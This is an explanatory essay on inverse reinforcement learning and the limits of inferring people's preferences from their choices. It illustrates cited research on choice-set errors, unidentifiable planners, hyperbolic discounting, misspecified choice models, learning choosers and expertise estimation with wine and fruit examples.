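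The true rewards start to matter when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely when it had been trained by a method that imitates behaviour without separating the reward from the environment. It developed a new way of crawling when the training method was designed to separate the reward from the environment.

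### Ranking the fruit

Ranking goods is closer to the robot's problem than to the route planner's. Asking whether the apple is better than the oranges means comparing the rewards of two different states, and a potential can raise or lower either one. If an observer runs an IRL program and ranks the goods by the rewards it lists, the ranking may only reflect how the program chose among reward functions that fit equally well.

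From behaviour in the original room, the observer can infer that walking to the apple is worth 2 more than taking the oranges. If she assumes that the walk is no pleasure in itself, the apple alone must be worth at least 2 more than the bowl of oranges. By monotonicity, six oranges are better than one, so one apple is also better than one orange. The inference fails for Ben only because he likes the walk. The assumption about walking is therefore as necessary here as monotonicity was for the wine, and the observer can check it in a similar way, by seeing whether the person still walks to the far table when it is empty.

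She can also avoid the problem by moving the apple next to the bowl. When two actions are available in the same state and lead to the same next state, a potential changes both rewards equally, so she can infer the difference between the rewards from the choices. If taking each fruit is worth the same as before, Ann will now take the apple over the oranges about 95% of the time and Ben about 27%.

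The choice between two glasses of wine already has this form, as long as the rest of the evening is the same whichever glass the person takes. If the larger glass means leaving the car behind and paying for a taxi, the person is choosing between two sequences, and the observer again has to separate the value of the wine from the value of what follows.

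## When the observer misjudges what people know or how they choose

Suppose a guest takes 125 ml of X after a waiter has removed a 250 ml glass of Y, but the observer believes the Y was still there. The observer concludes that X is a better wine than Y, although the guest's choice shows only that a small glass of X is better than nothing.

The observer's error grows with the amount of B she wrongly thinks the chooser turned down. In the earlier example, one A was equally likely to be worth 3 or 1, and one B was worth 1. If the chooser could see only one A, taking it is no evidence about its value, so the probability that A is worth 3 should stay at 0.5. An observer who wrongly thinks the chooser turned down one B raises it to 0.64, and one who imagines ten B raises it to 0.88. The error also grows with repetition. If the observer sees the same chooser take one A five times, each time without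 noticing two B, she will be 99% sure that A is worth 3.

The mistake also distorts what an observer infers from sales figures. Suppose everyone in a shop values one unit of A and one unit of B equally, and two units of B cost the same as one unit of A. If 30% of shoppers don't notice B and buy A, an observer may conclude that 30% of shoppers think A is at least twice as good as B.

### When the observer has the wrong list of options

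Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested such errors in simulations. A simulated person picked the best route they could across a grid with patches of lava. A program inferred the person's reward function from that route and then planned its own route. The next table compares programs that had the wrong list of options with programs that had the right one. A negative loss means the error helped.

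| The program's error | Could the person take the best option on either list? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out options the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2. The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference, but the worst case in the bottom row lost 24.7. There the person sometimes took the worst option on the program's list because the better ones weren't actually available, and the program inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

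Freedman and colleagues suggest that a program should lean towards assuming too many options. An observer who sees a guest choose the small glass can't safely follow this advice. Wrongly assuming that the Y was available does no harm if the guest would have turned it down, but the observer is trying to find out whether the guest would have done so.

It is safer to point to the larger glass and let the guest choose again. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar method for people who teach a robot by demonstration. After the first demonstrations, the robot directs the person's attention to features those demonstrations left unclear. It then assumes that, in the new demonstrations, the person was careful about these features and less careful about the others.

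### Opposite values and the same choices

Suppose the observer knows every option the person had, and even what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she still can't infer what the person wants without assuming something about how the person chooses. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including reasoning, false beliefs and biases.

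The four people in this table have different values and different planners. Value is proportional to amount.

| Person | Value of 125 ml of X | Value of 125 ml of Y | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 3 | 1 | Takes the better glass |
| Dan | 1 | 3 | Tries to take the better glass, but always mistakes each wine for the other |
| Eve | −3 | −1 | Takes the worse glass |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | Counts each millilitre of X as three, and takes the glass with the higher count |

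All four take 125 ml of X over 250 ml of Y. They all switch to Y when there is more than three times as much Y as X, and they all take the larger of two glasses of the same wine. But a host who wanted to please them should serve X to Clara, Y to Dan and neither to Eve. It makes no difference what Finn gets.

Eve is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's general construction. Any explanation of someone's behaviour can be replaced by one in which all their values are reversed and they are as bad at pursuing the reversed values as they were good at pursuing the original ones. Dan is a more believable version, since people sometimes mix up two glasses.

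Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't let us rule out everyone but Clara. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such program also lets us calculate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. An explanation like Finn's comes close to this minimum, because it just describes the behaviour and adds that the person wants nothing. Eve's explanation is Clara's with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer.

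The right explanation of a real person is probably longer than Finn's, because it has to say which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the right explanation is longer. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

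This problem is harder than the one with Ann and Ben, whose rewards differed only by reward shaping. An observer could tell Ann from Ben by locking a door, but no change to the room or the wines would help the observer tell Clara from Eve, because they make the same choices in every situation.

### How an observer might tell them apart

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that she can't get from their behaviour. They don't think the task is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must already share such assumptions.

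The argument from the small glass already relies on two of these assumptions. Line 1, that people don't take what they like less, rules out Dan and Eve. Monotonicity rules out Eve and Finn. Only Clara satisfies both. The theorem gives no new reason to doubt either assumption, but it shows that no amount of watching people choose could replace them. An observer should worry about Dan, because his mistake is an ordinary one, but not much about Eve, since nobody seems to choose wine the way she does.

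The observer can test for Dan's mistake by letting him taste both glasses first. If he then switches to Y, she can conclude that he had mixed them up. A sceptic could say that Dan preferred X all along and that tasting the wines confused him. The test therefore relies on the assumption that tasting corrects mistakes about wine, which is much easier to accept than an assumption about which wine Dan prefers.

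Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. She makes the same call in both cases, but her values are opposite. If Alice were a computer program, we could look at whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would need to know what the parts of the program represented, which is much harder with a brain.

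Asking Alice would be easier, assuming she would answer honestly. Occam's razor may also work better when the observer has more to explain. Finn's explanation is short if the observer only has to account for which glass he takes. It may no longer be among the shortest if she also has to account for what he says about wine, how his brain works and why humans enjoy drinking at all. This is a reason for optimism, but it isn't a proof.

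### Models of ignorant and inconsistent people

One practical response is to build specific human biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short initial delay and more slowly after that.

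Suppose a woman values a glass of X at 3 and a glass of Y at 2, and a delay of h hours divides the value by 1 + h. In two hours she will pass a bar that serves Y, and an hour after that she will reach home, where she has a bottle of X. She wants only one drink. Now, the Y is worth 2/3, or 0.67, and the X is worth 3/4, or 0.75, so she plans to wait for the X. When she reaches the bar, the Y is worth 2 and the X only 1.5, so she drinks the Y. With an ordinary discount factor she would never change her mind, because each hour would multiply both values by the same amount.

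An observer who treats the woman's visits to the bar as random noise will eventually become confident that she prefers Y, because she gives in every evening and the visits don't average out as noise would. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting can also use the fact that she bought the X in advance. That observer still has to decide whether her plan or her choice at the bar better reflects what she wants, because the model doesn't determine which.

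*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews later attempts of this kind. Chan and colleagues tried many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduce them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

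### Which wrong models still give the right answer

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so an observer needs to know which errors matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines this for three common models, assuming unlimited data. It works out when the inferred reward function would have the same best plans as the true one, and when it would rank all plans in the same order.

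| The observer assumes that people | She gets the best plans right if they really | She gets the whole ranking right if they really |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a best action | Do exactly that, and take every action that ties for best | (Never guaranteed) |
| Follow the logit rule, valuing each action as if they will choose perfectly afterwards | Take every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Follow this rule, with any β |
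| Follow the maximum-entropy model, which allows for noise in later choices too | Meet a condition with no simple description | Follow this model, with any amount of noise |

The logit model is the most robust. An observer who uses it can be wrong about how often people make each mistake and still identify the best plan, as long as people take the best action more often than any other.

All three models can give wrong answers if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose Ann's rewards are the same as before (2 for the oranges, −1 for the walk and 5 for the apple) but her discount factor is 0.5, so she usually takes the oranges. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 1 and fixes the reward for leaving at 0 will infer that the walk is worth −3.5, mistaking Ann's impatience for a strong dislike of walking.

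The observer's model predicts Ann's choices in that room perfectly, but it fails if the observer offers Ann the apple straight away on condition that Ann takes the walk afterwards. The observer expects this offer to be worth 5 − 3.5, or 1.5, to Ann, so she predicts that Ann will prefer the oranges. In fact the offer is worth 5 − 0.5, or 4.5, and Ann takes the apple.

These results leave open whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. A good fit to behaviour does not show that the model is correct, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the maximum-entropy model can fit any behaviour in which people take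 every action sometimes, whether or not they choose as the model assumes.

Offering a choice between two glasses of wine avoids the worst of these errors, as long as the rest of the evening is the same either way. The observer only needs to assume that people take the glass they like better more than half the time. She can then repeat the offer until she knows which glass that is. She can also estimate the exchange rate fairly reliably, because under this assumption people take each option equally often only when the two are worth the same to them.

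### Choosers who are still learning

So far the chooser's habits have been fixed, but a beginner's choices change as they discover what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who learns how good each option is by trying it. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. The paper is purely theoretical.

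They consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret learner* may choose badly at first, but the average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. For example, someone might lose 10 units of value over the first 100 choices and 100 units over the first 10,000, an average loss of 0.1 falling to 0.01. A *Boltzmann learner* follows the logit rule using estimates of each option's value that get closer to the truth over time.

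When the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best option simply by guessing that it is whatever the person took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's own loss.

But no method can guarantee that the observer learns how much better the best option is. Someone who always takes X has no regret whether X is far better than everything else or all the options are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of prediction, there is some no-regret learner for whom the average error in the estimated rewards doesn't shrink to zero.

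A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they keep taking every option sometimes. The observer counts how often the person has taken each option and uses the logit rule to infer the options' values, as if the person had been choosing this way all along. Suppose β is 1 and X is better than Y by 1, but a beginner picks at random for 100 evenings before learning this. The observer's estimate of the difference would typically be about 0.47 after 200 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner improves fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices. The guarantee holds only after the person has tried every option, and the observer must know β. The researchers also prove a similar result for sequences of actions.

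A no-regret learner's choices reveal enough to make the inference from the small glass. If a beginner of this kind tries both glasses and settles on 125 ml of X over 250 ml of Y, the small glass is at least as good to them as the large one. By monotonicity, 250 ml of X would be better still, so X is the better wine for them. But it is hard for the observer to know that the beginner is a no-regret learner, because someone who gave up on Y after one bad bottle would look the same. The proofs also assume that learning doesn't change the person's tastes, which may not be true of wine.

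### Predicting choices in new circumstances

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes she knows what the chooser believes and tries to infer what the chooser wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the reverse problem for AI systems. The observer can see how well the system is doing by its own standard, but doesn't know how it thinks the world works. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system always takes the action it expects to turn out best, and that it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They ask what she can predict about its behaviour in a different environment.

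Bellot and colleagues give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at one level. Two sets of beliefs fit all the existing data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer can't tell which set the AI holds, so she can't tell which treatment it would choose.

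The data imply that the AI must expect the success rate of treatment 1 to be between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than that of treatment 0. The range is this wide because only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the AI could believe almost anything about how the other 60% would respond.

If 90% of the patients taking the drug had already had that blood pressure, the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Among patients at that level, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Treatment 1 would therefore succeed for at least 90% of all patients taking the drug, and treatment 0 for at most 55% (45% from patients at that level, plus the other 10%).

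Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way, and show that watching the AI in several environments can tighten the limits. But if the AI learns only that something about the environment has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret this, she can't rule out any decision.

For example, a guest may have taken the small glass of X at every dinner because he believes that Y keeps him awake. The host can't predict his choice at a lunch party from the dinners alone, because she doesn't know whether he thinks Y at lunchtime would still affect his sleep.

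### Estimating who the experts are

Several methods try to handle mistakes by estimating who makes fewer of them. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) is an early example, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) takes the same general approach. A program estimates how skilled each of several people is from how they do a task, and gives more weight to the skilled ones when it infers the reward function. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) assumes each person has an unknown level of expertise between 0 and 1. It models everyone's behaviour as a mixture of the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, and also estimates how likely each action is to be the best one.

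A program that sees only people's choices judges their expertise much as if it were choosing wine judges by their verdicts. Suppose six people choose A over an equal amount of B nine times out of ten, and four choose B over A just as often. The program assumes that all ten have the same preferences and follow the logit rule, each with their own nonnegative β. If it supposes that A is better, it can explain the six people's choices well but has to treat the other four as choosing at random. If it supposes that B is better, it has to treat the six as choosing at random. The first hypothesis fits the data better because it explains more people's choices, so the program concludes that A is better and that the four who prefer B have no expertise.

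A smaller group can also outweigh a larger one if its choices are more consistent. If the six took A only 70% of the time and the four took B 95% of the time, the best fit would be that B is better and the six are novices. But people can be consistent because of a habit or a shared mistake, and the four may just have different tastes. Allowing β to be negative, so that some people could be reliably wrong, wouldn't help, because the program could then fit everyone's choices equally well whichever good was better. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

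These methods make more sense when people clearly share a goal and the program can watch them in many situations. Someone who keeps dropping the cup is probably bad at pouring, so the program can reasonably trust them less on the next step too. With wine, the observer needs evidence of expertise that doesn't depend on which wine people prefer, such as whether they can tell which of three glasses holds a different wine from the other two.

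*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that estimating expertise does not settle whether the right reward can provably be recovered from flawed demonstrations alone. Its method instead requires the observer to state in advance how far from the best each person's behaviour might be, then finds every reward function consistent with those limits. This avoids circular reasoning if the limits come from a source other than the choices themselves.

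The same idea works for a single choice. Suppose one B is worth 1, and the observer is confident that a person's mistakes never lose them more than 0.5. If they take one A over two B, A must be worth at least 1.5, so it is better than B. Suppose a second person has the same tastes but is less careful, with mistakes that could lose them up to 2. If this person takes four B over one A, A can't be worth more than 6. Together the two choices put A's value between 1.5 and 6.

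The extra B that the first person turned down is therefore a margin for error. The conclusion that A is better would still hold despite any mistake that left them worse off by less than one B. If they had turned down three B, it would hold despite any mistake that left them worse off by less than two.
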